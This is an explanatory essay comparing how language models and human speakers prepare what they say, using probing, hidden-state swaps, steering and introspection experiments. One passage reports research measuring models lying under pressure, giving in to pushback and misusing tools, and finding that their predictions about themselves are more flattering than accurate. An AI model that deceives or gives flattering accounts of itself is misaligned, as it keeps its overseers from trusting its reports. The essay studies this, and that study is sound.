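When Castellucci and colleagues stimulated certain areas of patients' frontal lobes, the patients took longer to reply. Nobody can transfer a prepared reply from one person's brain to another's, but activation patching does something close to this in language models by copying a hidden state from one prompt into another. Researchers can also weaken or strengthen a single concept within a hidden state. The experiments that steered response length and final answers changed hidden states throughout the response, so they could not show whether the model relies on something it computed before the first word. Changing the states at one token and looking for an effect several words later is more informative.

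### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, and the layers above it respond only to the first. A probe can still learn to read the second. If researchers change the second number, the probe's prediction will change but the model's output won't.

A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on illustrates a different problem. At "6", a probe can predict that the number five places later will be 16, because it is always 10 more. But the probe is doing the addition. The model doesn't have to compute 16 until it has written 14, when it can just add 2.

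The results of changing a hidden state can be misleading too. If researchers replaced the state at "6" with the state at "7" from a list of odd numbers, the model might continue with 9, 11, 13. The number five places later would also change, although the model had not prepared it. So a successful swap may show only that the model uses what it has just read.

This is why Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning require the model to represent the later word itself, and require that representation to cause the model to write the word. For backward planning, the representation must also cause the model to write suitable words before it.

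### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the coming noun. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 that called for "a" and 105 that called for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without looking ahead, so the informative cases are those that need "an".

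To find representations of the noun, they used *transcoders*, additional networks that imitate one part of each layer. A transcoder represents the input to that part as 163,840 numbers called features, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature is active for only one concept, and researchers can identify that concept from the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

At the word "is", the largest model they analysed in this way, Qwen3-14B, had active features for "accountant". These activated other features that promote "an", which raised the probability of "an". The smaller models in the family did less well:

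| Model | Did it write "an" where needed? | Features for the coming noun in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B | No, always "a" | Rarely any |
| Qwen3-4B and 8B | Sometimes | Far fewer when the model was wrong than when it was right |
| Qwen3-14B | In more than 80% of cases | Many, whether it was right or wrong |

The researchers then set the features for the noun to zero where a model had correctly written "an", which made "an" less likely. Where the model had wrongly written "a", they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because models write "a" by default.

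The noun seems to affect the article mostly through intermediate features, as one would expect if the model works out which article the noun requires. Hanna and Ameisen checked whether strengthening "accountant" strengthens "an" merely because their vectors are similar. They held all other features fixed, which left only the direct effect. This effect was much weaker, and multiplying the features now did harm as often as it helped.

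Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for the second task, in which some animals leave and the model has to finish a sentence about how many remain. The model should write "is" if one remains and "are" otherwise, and it is unlikely to have stored "is 1 dog" as a unit. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always wrote "is" when one remained. Smaller ones often wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb.

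The ability is also inconsistent. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" has to match the noun's gender, no model wrote "la" in more than about 60% of the cases that needed it, and few features for the upcoming noun were active. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan separately for each situation, starting with those that matter most for predicting text.

These experiments are good evidence of planning, but only one or two words ahead. In Levelt's terms, they also concern the Formulator rather than conceptual preparation. A person who says "an accountant" also has to find the noun before choosing the article, but has usually decided what to say by then.

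### The animal task with swapped states

Hanna and Ameisen also repeated Dong and colleagues' task, in which models continue a story with a new animal. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and used nearly the same instruction. For each model, they kept only the stories (usually more than 600) with one of its four most common animals, and trained a probe with 64 hidden units to predict the animal. They used only the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, so text from the response could not help the probe.

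For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues also tested, the F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first, while guessing would score about 0.25. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored close to 0.6, and the other models scored below 0.5. These results confirm the original finding that, for some models, a probe can predict the animal before the response begins. But the probe could do so from the second layer on, which is very early for a plan and suggests that much of the signal comes from simple properties of the opening sentence.

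To see whether the models use this information, Hanna and Ameisen paired each story with another that had led to a different animal. In one story, Mia and Dad are polishing their car, and the model continues with "a small, curious fox". Suppose the other story led to a dog. The researchers copied the hidden states at the last token of the dog story's prompt, at all layers, into the same position in the fox story. The response then has to begin with the same token as the dog story's response, and attention can draw on the copied states at every later token. If these states contain a plan for a dog that the model uses, the model should write about a dog instead of a fox.

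The animal changed to the one in the second story in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and it changed at all in fewer than 30%. Roughly these figures would be expected if the swap only disturbed the model. If 30% of the animals changed, and each new animal was a random choice among the other three, the new animal would match the second story in 10% of cases. Changing the first word of the response may disturb the model enough to change the animal.

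Hanna and Ameisen also argue that planning is unlikely here because the words before the animal don't prepare for it. Many animals besides foxes can be small and curious. This is a reasonable argument against backward planning, but a model could plan to mention a fox without first writing anything that hints at it.

#### What the swap leaves in place

The swap changes only the last token of the prompt. When the model is about to write "fox", it can still use the original hidden states at all the earlier tokens, such as "Mia", "Dad" and "car". If whatever favours a fox is also present there, it could still lead the model to write "fox" after the swap. The model could also choose the animal only when it reaches that word, using the hidden states from the story.

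Rhyming couplets show that this matters in practice. Ma and Rui did the same kind of swap, copying the states of all layers at a single token. For example, when the first line ended in "fright", they copied in states from a version ending in "fear", either at the last word of the line or at the line break after it. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the new word.

| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
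|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In three of these four models, swapping only the states at the line break would have had practically no effect, even though the second line of a couplet depends on the first. The information was in the states at the word before the line break, which this swap would not have changed. The 67% for Gemma-3-27B shows that a swap of this kind can work when the model does rely on the chosen token.

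The result for animals is therefore stronger evidence against a plan held at the last token of the prompt than against planning in general. This is still a problem for Dong and colleagues, because they define response planning in terms of the hidden state at that token. But it doesn't show that the models had no information about which animal was coming. One could test this by finding the direction that separates the hidden states for "fox" stories from those for "dog" stories, then changing the hidden states along that direction at every token of the prompt while leaving everything else about the story intact.

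The swap could also work for some properties and not others. Nobody has done it for the number of reasoning steps or the outline of an answer. A copied state might well carry over the general form of a response, such as a list, partly because the first few words often determine that form.

### Readable in three models, used in one

In the largest model of each family, Ma and Rui's probes could predict the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. On ordinary text, a probe predicting the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency alone. The probes predicted the rhyme far more accurately, though it was also about eight tokens away on average.

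Ma and Rui swapped hidden states in Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. Up to about layer 30, swapping the state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line. After that, swapping the state at the line break changed it instead. The effect was largest at layer 33, where 63% of the second lines took the new rhyme. The model seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break and then read it from there. Five *attention heads*, the components that carry information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of the effect.

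In the other models, the line break probably contains the rhyme because attention at that token picks up information about the word just before it. Later tokens then attend to the original word instead of this copy. The experiment used only five pairs of couplets with 20 completions each, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large to be due to sampling.

Gemma-3-27B meets the condition for forward planning if a rhyme sound counts as a concept. But the swaps at the last word in the other models are much like the swap of "6" for "7". The state at "fright" contains the sound of "fright", which the model has just read, and replacing it has nearly the same effect as editing the prompt. A model can use this sound later without having already looked for a word to rhyme with it.

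### Does the rest of the line prepare for the rhyme?

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed its features for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, it instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for simpler ways to measure what Lindsey and colleagues had found.

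Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the lines for each rhyme and took the difference between the averages for two rhymes, much as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no". They then added 1.5 times this difference to the model's hidden state at a single token, either the last word of a new first line or the line break.

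Given a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When it was steered towards words like "pain", it ended the line with "sun and rain" instead. In almost all models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

In the test for backward planning, the model received only "And stood for years, enduring every", with the first line and the last word removed, and supplied the next word. If the model had chosen these words to lead up to a rhyme with "brick", it should now produce such a word more often than it would after lines written for other rhymes. All 23 models did. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

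Hanna and Ameisen came to a different conclusion about couplets. They weakened the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. In the larger Qwen3 models, the second line took the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so there was forward planning. Some of the words before the rhyme also changed. But when they removed the last word and had the model fill it in again, while still steering the model, the changed words led to the new rhyme no more often than the original words had. They found no strong evidence of backward planning.

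Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies handled the first line. Hanna and Ameisen left it in the prompt and steered the model there, so the model could find the new rhyme whatever the second line contained. Maar and colleagues removed it, so the model had only the second line to use. Their test is therefore more sensitive to small amounts of preparation.

It also counts very short preparation. In "sun and rain", the words "sun and" are enough to suggest "rain", and the rest of the line could have been the same for any rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information into the second line, and they usually had a noticeable effect only towards its end. In Hanna and Ameisen's larger models, features for "near the end of a line" caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened a feature for "night" in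 an unrelated story, a model produced "in the night", though only about 10% of such attempts with Qwen3-14B produced coherent text that had adapted to the word. These results are consistent with a model that prepares a phrase of a few words, not a whole line.

Maar and colleagues also had the models answer questions about, for example, an eye or a heart, and steered them from one answer to the other. In all 23 models, the proportion of "a" to "an" shifted with the noun. This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, whose smallest models always wrote "a". But the steering adds the average difference in hidden states between questions about eyes and questions about hearts, which contains everything that differs between them. If the model has already prepared to write "an" by the end of a question about an eye, adding this difference could change the article directly rather than through the noun.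 Hanna and Ameisen ruled this out for their models by holding the other features fixed, but Maar and colleagues report no similar check.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as forward planning. Maar and colleagues accept steering at the last word of the first line as evidence of it, and this steering works in every model. Ma and Rui would attribute the effect to the model's use of the rhyme word. Both studies tested steering at the line break, and their results agree. It had a pronounced effect in only two of Maar and colleagues' models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

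#### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out criteria that apply to any text. While a model is choosing its next token, a feature counts as planning for a later token if it promotes that token, and if suppressing it has three effects:

1. The next token changes.
2. At least one token between the next one and the later one changes.
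3. The later token disappears from the output.

They call it *improvisation* when a feature that promotes the token matters only immediately before the token appears. They exclude cases where the later token already occurs in the prompt or where suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Gemma-3-27B, continued the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of its features met the criteria for planning. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the very end of the line, so the model seems to have chosen the rhyme only at that point.

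The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires an instruction ending in "x[1]" (programmers count from zero). After writing the name of the list, the model had to choose between a comma, to add that instruction, and a closing bracket. At that point, a feature for "1" was already active, eight tokens before the model wrote the "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket, and the program no longer worked. In other places, the model improvised, sometimes from one token to the next.

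The example is convincing because the comma makes sense only if something follows it. However, the third criterion adds less than it seems to. Once the model has closed the bracket, there is no place left for the "1", so it would disappear even if the feature had merely favoured commas. The feature is a plausible plan because it promotes "1" in particular.

Another of their examples shows how the criteria can be met without a plan. The model had to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, whose formula contains the factor (n + 2). According to the analysis, the model was planning for this "2" as early as the word "find" in the task description, in the first layer. But "find" would normally come before the words that say what to find. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the state at "find" could not then depend on which number the model had to compute. Suppressing a feature there may have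 changed what the model did next without removing a plan.

Nainani and colleagues also compared the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions with its base version. The base version reliably solved the cases that required only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. They conclude that the later training refines an ability the base model already has. Hanna and Ameisen found no consistent difference. Their base models were slightly better at "a" and "an" but clearly worse at "is" and "are".

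All the open models in these experiments are small by current standards, and planning mostly increased with size, so the strongest models may plan further ahead. But those models are harder to test, because outsiders can't change the hidden states of a model whose developer keeps it private.

### When people have to change what they prepared

Psycholinguists can change what a person has to say after the person has started preparing, though they can't swap the messages in two people's heads. If the original preparation doesn't affect what happens next, the speaker probably wasn't relying on it. If it does, how the speaker handles the change shows how firmly they had committed to the original message.

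In *Repairing inappropriately specified utterances*, Boland, Hartsuiker and colleagues (2005) asked what happens when a speaker has prepared to say "blue square" and then needs to say "dark blue square". The speaker could insert "dark" into the prepared phrase or discard the phrase and start again.

They ran two experiments to tell these apart. In the first, people said one phrase aloud and then another that was one word longer or shorter. Saying the first phrase used up its plan, so people had to prepare the second from scratch. In the second experiment, people prepared the first phrase but had to say the longer or shorter one instead.

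If people always start again, the difference between adding and removing a word should be about the same in both experiments. If they revise, adding a word should take longer than removing one in the second experiment, because they have to find the new word rather than just leave one out. There was no difference between adding and removing in the first experiment, but adding took longer in the second, so people seem to have kept the prepared phrase and edited it.

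This is evidence that speakers *use* what they have prepared, and swapping hidden states is meant to test whether models do too. It also suggests that speakers are only loosely committed to what they prepared, since they can change one part and keep the rest. But adding "dark" changes both the message and the words, so the experiment doesn't show at which stage speakers made the revision. Adding one adjective is also a much smaller revision than a speaker has to make after learning halfway through a story that the listener has already heard it.

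In *Concurrent processing of words and their replacements during speech*, Hartsuiker, Catchpole and colleagues (2008) made the change later, when people had already begun to name a picture. Sometimes a second picture replaced the first, and they had to abandon the first name and say the second. Speakers sometimes broke off the first word ("mush— scooter") and sometimes finished it before saying the second ("mushroom… scooter").

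On some trials, the second picture was degraded and therefore harder to recognise. This delayed "scooter", but people also took longer to say "mushroom". If they had stopped talking before they began to work on the new word, only "scooter" should have been delayed. They must have been preparing "scooter" while they were still saying "mushroom", and the harder the preparation was, the more it slowed their speech.

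A second experiment tested whether people stopped later because a degraded picture is harder to notice. They had to stop when the picture changed but did not have to name the new one. The degraded picture now made no difference to when they stopped, so the delay in the first experiment came from preparing the new word.

People who have started a word are thus briefly committed to it, and may finish it even after they know it is wrong. They are not as committed to what comes next, which they can start to replace before they stop. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka studied speakers who noticed a larger dog while saying "the star" and still said "the small dog" fluently. These speakers had an easier task because they had not yet reached the phrase they needed to change.

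#### Giving a model the wrong article

Hanna and Ameisen ran an experiment fairly close to this in models. They gave each model the wrong article or verb, as if the model had already written it, and let the model continue. A model that was about to write "an accountant", for example, had to continue after "a" instead. It could keep its noun and write "a accountant", or switch to a noun that fits the article.

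Most models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the intended noun over 80% of the time after the right article. After the wrong article, even the best models did so only 30% to 40% of the time. So a model sometimes produces the intended noun even when it is ungrammatical, but more often the wrong article changes the noun. Many descriptions fit more than one noun (a bookkeeper also handles financial records, for example), so the change is often harmless.

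Switching does more harm when the later word is a number. When several animals remained but the researchers made the sentence continue with "is", smaller models still gave the right number, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B tended to write "1" to match the verb. These larger models are also better at choosing a verb that matches the number. A speaker who says "there is" by mistake can stop and start again with "there are". The models could also have corrected themselves, but the researchers counted only which number came next.

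## What models and speakers can report about what they meant to say

A speaker who says "there is" and then switches to "there are" has noticed that the first words were wrong, perhaps by comparing them with a memory of the intended ones. If a language model has prepared part of a response, researchers can test whether it can report what it prepared. They can ask it to predict its response beforehand, or they can change the output and ask afterwards whether the model meant it.

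### Predicting one's own behaviour

Chat models did badly when Dong and colleagues asked them how long their answers would be. Binder and colleagues had more success in 2024 when they trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical scenarios. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same responses, which suggests that a model has information about itself that other models lack. But Song and colleagues later found that models are good at predicting any model that resembles them and have no further advantage in predicting themselves, as Lindsey (2026) recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

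Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could also do well on Binder and colleagues' test by simulating itself, working out what it would answer if given the scenario. It would then be answering the question early rather than reading an existing plan.

In newer work, models show little knowledge specific to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models did things like giving in to pushback, misusing a tool or lying under pressure, and asked the models to predict these rates. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.04, or 0.24 if the models saw the exact test items. The correlation was 0.28 when the models were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The models seem to have relied on what they know about AI assistants. Asking them about themselves mainly made their answers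 more flattering. But these tests concern tendencies over many responses, so a model could fail them and still be able to report what it is about to write.

Self-reports, like probes, need a text-only baseline. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict how strongly their own hidden states favoured a fact they had learned (that the capital of France is Paris) when the prompt contained false evidence for another answer (Rome). Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a linear probe that received only the vectors for "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The probe was right 50% of the time, so the model's success doesn't show that it was reading its own hidden states.

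### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey tested whether models can recognise their own intentions after the fact. The experiment used nine of Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and worked as follows:

1. Show the model a sentence and ask which word comes to mind.
2. Write the answer for it, using a random word such as "bread". This is called *prefilling*.
3. Ask the model whether it meant to say that word or whether it was an accident.

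The model usually replies that the inserted word was an accident. In the critical condition, Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the model's hidden states at the tokens of the sentence, before the inserted word. The model then often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it.

Lindsey obtained the vector by recording the hidden state just before the model responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average state for other words. So the vector comes from a moment when the model is about to talk about bread.

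Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. Planting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 disown the word significantly less often, but only when Lindsey planted it at a layer slightly more than halfway up the model. The comparison included trials with a different, randomly chosen concept, so the effect depends on which concept is planted. Planting "bread" after the inserted word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many of the other models. The paper gives the rates only as graphs. The often-quoted success rate of about 20% comes from a different experiment in the same paper.

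A model could judge whether it meant to say an inserted word by working out from the text what it would have said, or by using what it had computed before the word appeared. The text was the same with and without the planted concept, so the model must have used its earlier hidden states. But those states need not represent an intention. The vector was added to the sentence, so the model may have processed the sentence as if it had something to do with bread, and then judged "bread" to be a natural response. Lindsey allows for such intermediate possibilities, and suggests the mechanism could be as simple as attention heads that check whether a word was likely given the earlier states.

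Lindsey also stresses that these abilities are "highly unreliable". Each experiment used only one or a few wordings, models never encounter planted vectors in training, and a vector for "bread" may also represent other things in the model. Lindsey defines introspection as requiring the model to represent its own state *as* its own, which the experiments don't test directly.

### Comparing the answer with the request

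*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), a follow-up on the open model Llama-3.1-70B, used eight prompts that leave the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Over 50 sampled responses to each prompt, the chat model's responses covered a much narrower range of topics than the base model's. The researchers conclude that the chat model commits to a topic before it produces its first token.

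A narrow range of topics makes a response's topic predictable, but it doesn't show when the model selects it. Because the researchers sampled the responses, the states before the first word can contain only a tendency to select haggis or pizza.

The researchers then inserted openings such as "Haggis is" and, after the model finished its answer, had it report whether somebody had written the beginning for it. It reliably detected short insertions in five of the eight subject areas, where it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced what the model had stored at the tokens of the user's prompt with what it stores for "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the five areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

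In the reverse case, when the model had freely chosen a food and the researchers swapped in the haggis prompt, it wrongly reported that its answer had been prefilled. Swapping from the first token produced this error in five of the eight areas. The researchers could produce it in all eight only by trying different moments for the swap.

The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to compare the answer with the prompt only when it has to report on that answer. Inserted openings also made the model less certain about the words that followed, but the researchers found that its explicit reports rely on a different mechanism.

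These results are weaker evidence of a remembered intention than they seem, because the second prompt names haggis. Anybody who saw a request to describe haggis followed by an essay about pizza would suspect a mistake, even if they had intended nothing themselves. The swap is close to editing the prompt, much like replacing "fright" with "fear" in the couplets. A better test would use two open prompts that lead the model to different foods without naming either.

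A model can also recognise its own writing without remembering an intention. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B can distinguish its own text from that of people and other models, often from just a sentence or two. It might therefore disown an inserted opening because the style isn't its own. But style can't explain the effect of the swaps, because they left the answer unchanged.

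### Noticing a planted concept

Most replications and criticisms concern the experiment in which Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into them and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected thought about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected.

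Open models can also detect planted concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), chat models did so at moderate rates with no false alarms. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported a planted concept in 42.3% of trials that had none, about as often as in trials that had one, so the ability comes from later training. Noticing a concept and naming it relied on largely separate mechanisms. This fits *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), in which models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and often made up a concept.

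Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect a change to their hidden states or only detect that something is odd. In an extra condition, they left the hidden states alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Both models still couldn't distinguish manipulation through the prompt from an injected thought when they had a separate answer option for it.

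A planted vector might also just disturb the answer. *Introspection or entropy*, a blog post on 14 open models, reports that planting concepts also shifts the answer to "Is the Earth flat?" towards "yes". Averaged across the models, this shift was about as large as the shift on the question about injected thoughts. In those tests, however, the vector was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers removed it before asking the question, which makes the task more like remembering an earlier state. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could still detect the concept. When the prompt explained how introspection in AI might work, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false positives by only 0.6%.

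These objections apply less to the experiment with the inserted word. If the model were responding only to a general sense that something is odd, it should disown "bread" rather than accept it, and inserting an unrelated concept should work as well as inserting the matching one. But outsiders can't repeat that experiment on Claude, because they have no access to its hidden states.

### Hearing a word you didn't say

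Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) ran a similar experiment on people in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*. They analysed data from 78 Swedish speakers who did a Stroop task, in which people see colour words in letters of a different colour and name the colour of the letters. For example, if the word "green" appears in grey letters, the right answer is "grey".

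The participants wore headphones that blocked outside sound and played back their own voices. During the task, the researchers secretly recorded them saying "grey" (*grå*) and "green" (*grön*). On four of the 250 trials, when a participant said one of these words, the headphones played the recording of the other. For example, a participant said "grey" but heard "green", which was also the word on the screen. The screen then showed the question "What did you say?"

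The researchers left out all trials after a participant's first detection, because people who know about the trick start to look for it. In 92 of the remaining 155 trials, the recording was well synchronised with the participant's speech. Participants detected the swap in 32% of these, and very few were certain. Even 32% is a generous count, because it includes people who did not say they had noticed something strange until the researchers revealed the trick.

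Including the less well synchronised trials, participants missed the swap 91 times. The table sorts these 91 trials by response. Its wording fits trials in which people said "grey" and heard "green", but the counts include the reverse swap:

| Response | Trials |
|---|---|
| Answered "green" | 35 |
| Corrected themselves, for example "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Answered "grey", but said in an interview afterwards that this was a correction | 27 |
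| Answered "grey", and it was unclear what they believed | 14 |

In the first three rows, which make up 85% of the undetected swaps, the participants believed they had said the word they heard. After ordinary trials, 99.4% of answers to the same question repeated what the person had said, so inattention can't explain the result.

### Did the speakers know what they meant?

Lind and colleagues present this as a challenge to accounts like Levelt's, in which speakers start with a clear preverbal message and check their words against it. They argue that speakers who did this should immediately notice a word that somebody else had inserted. They prefer the view, which they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, that speakers often begin with only an approximate idea of what they want to say and listen to themselves partly to find out what they meant.

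The responses in the table support a narrower conclusion. In 42 trials, participants corrected themselves or gave the right answer as a correction. They thought they had made a slip, so they must still have known which word they had meant to say. They would respond this way if they compared the word they heard with the one they had intended. In the 35 trials where participants reported the inserted word, they may also have thought they had misspoken, because the question asked what they had *said*.

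The result is harder to reconcile with Levelt's idea that speakers can also check their inner speech before they pronounce it. The participants' inner speech should have contained "grey", so this check would have found no error, giving them reason to doubt that the mistake was theirs. Lind and colleagues infer that people either can't use this inner check while speaking aloud or let their hearing override it. The second possibility would require only a small change to Levelt's theory, in which speakers already monitor themselves by listening.

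Critics raised three further objections, which Lind and colleagues answered in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (2015). The first was that participants detected 73% of the swaps across all trials. Lind and colleagues replied that this figure includes people who already knew about the trick. On each person's first swap, the detection rate was 38%, and half of those swaps were badly synchronised. This is a good reply, and it doesn't depend on which later trials one excludes.

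The second objection was that the recordings didn't sound the way people hear their own voice when they speak, so they may have distracted speakers rather than given them feedback. The researchers didn't test whether a stranger's voice would work equally well. They reply that this doesn't matter for their theory, which allows any plausible speech to influence what people think they said.

The third was that the Stroop task is demanding and leaves people with less capacity to monitor themselves. Lind and colleagues reply that it makes monitoring unusually easy, because each trial has one correct answer, which participants have just seen on the screen. But this also limits what the experiment can show about planning, because the colour of the letters determines what participants should say. They are unlikely to have the vague intentions that the researchers' own theory describes. The experiment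 therefore doesn't show whether Ana knows what she means when she starts persuading Ben to see the film.

### How similar are the two experiments?

In both experiments, the researchers replaced a word that the model or speaker had produced or would have produced. Both sometimes accepted the replacement, and both sometimes explained it wrongly. The model made up a reason for having thought of bread, and the speakers blamed a slip they had not made.

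Less obviously, the inserted word in both experiments matched something already present. Lindsey had to plant the concept of bread, whereas Lind and colleagues' participants had just read "green" and had to stop themselves from saying it. Lind and colleagues expect people to reject a word that makes no sense in context, such as "mat" for a picture of a cat. They could test how much the earlier activity matters by inserting a colour that was not on the screen. If people detected "blue" far more often than "green", their reports would be closer to the model's, which treated "bread" as unintended unless the concept was already present.

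The two cases differ in what happened before the question. The speaker said "grey", and could in principle have known this from mouth movements and from sound conducted through the skull. The model never wrote any word other than "bread". It can't be mistaken about which word is in its response, only about whether it chose that word.

The experiments also differed in what they altered. Lind and colleagues changed the sound of a word as the participant was saying it, but not what the participant meant to say. Lindsey changed the text and also the hidden states from before the word, which would be like changing what the speaker had meant to say. The closest equivalent of the human experiment is therefore inserting text without planting a concept in the hidden states. Models, like people, may be less likely to detect a substitute when it is plausible. Claude usually disowned a random word inserted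 this way, but when G. and Lindsey inserted openings that suited the prompt, such as one about Socrates after a request to think of a philosopher, Llama reliably detected them in only five of the eight areas.

Models and people also have different access to their earlier states. A model's hidden states from before the inserted word stay the same unless researchers change them, and the model can attend to them when asked about the word. A speaker has to rely on memory while the sound of the wrong word is still fresh.

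Finally, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say the word, while Lind and colleagues asked what the participant had said. To make the experiments more comparable, researchers could show people the question "Did you mean to say that?" Participants would presumably have answered no in the 42 trials in which they thought they were correcting a slip.
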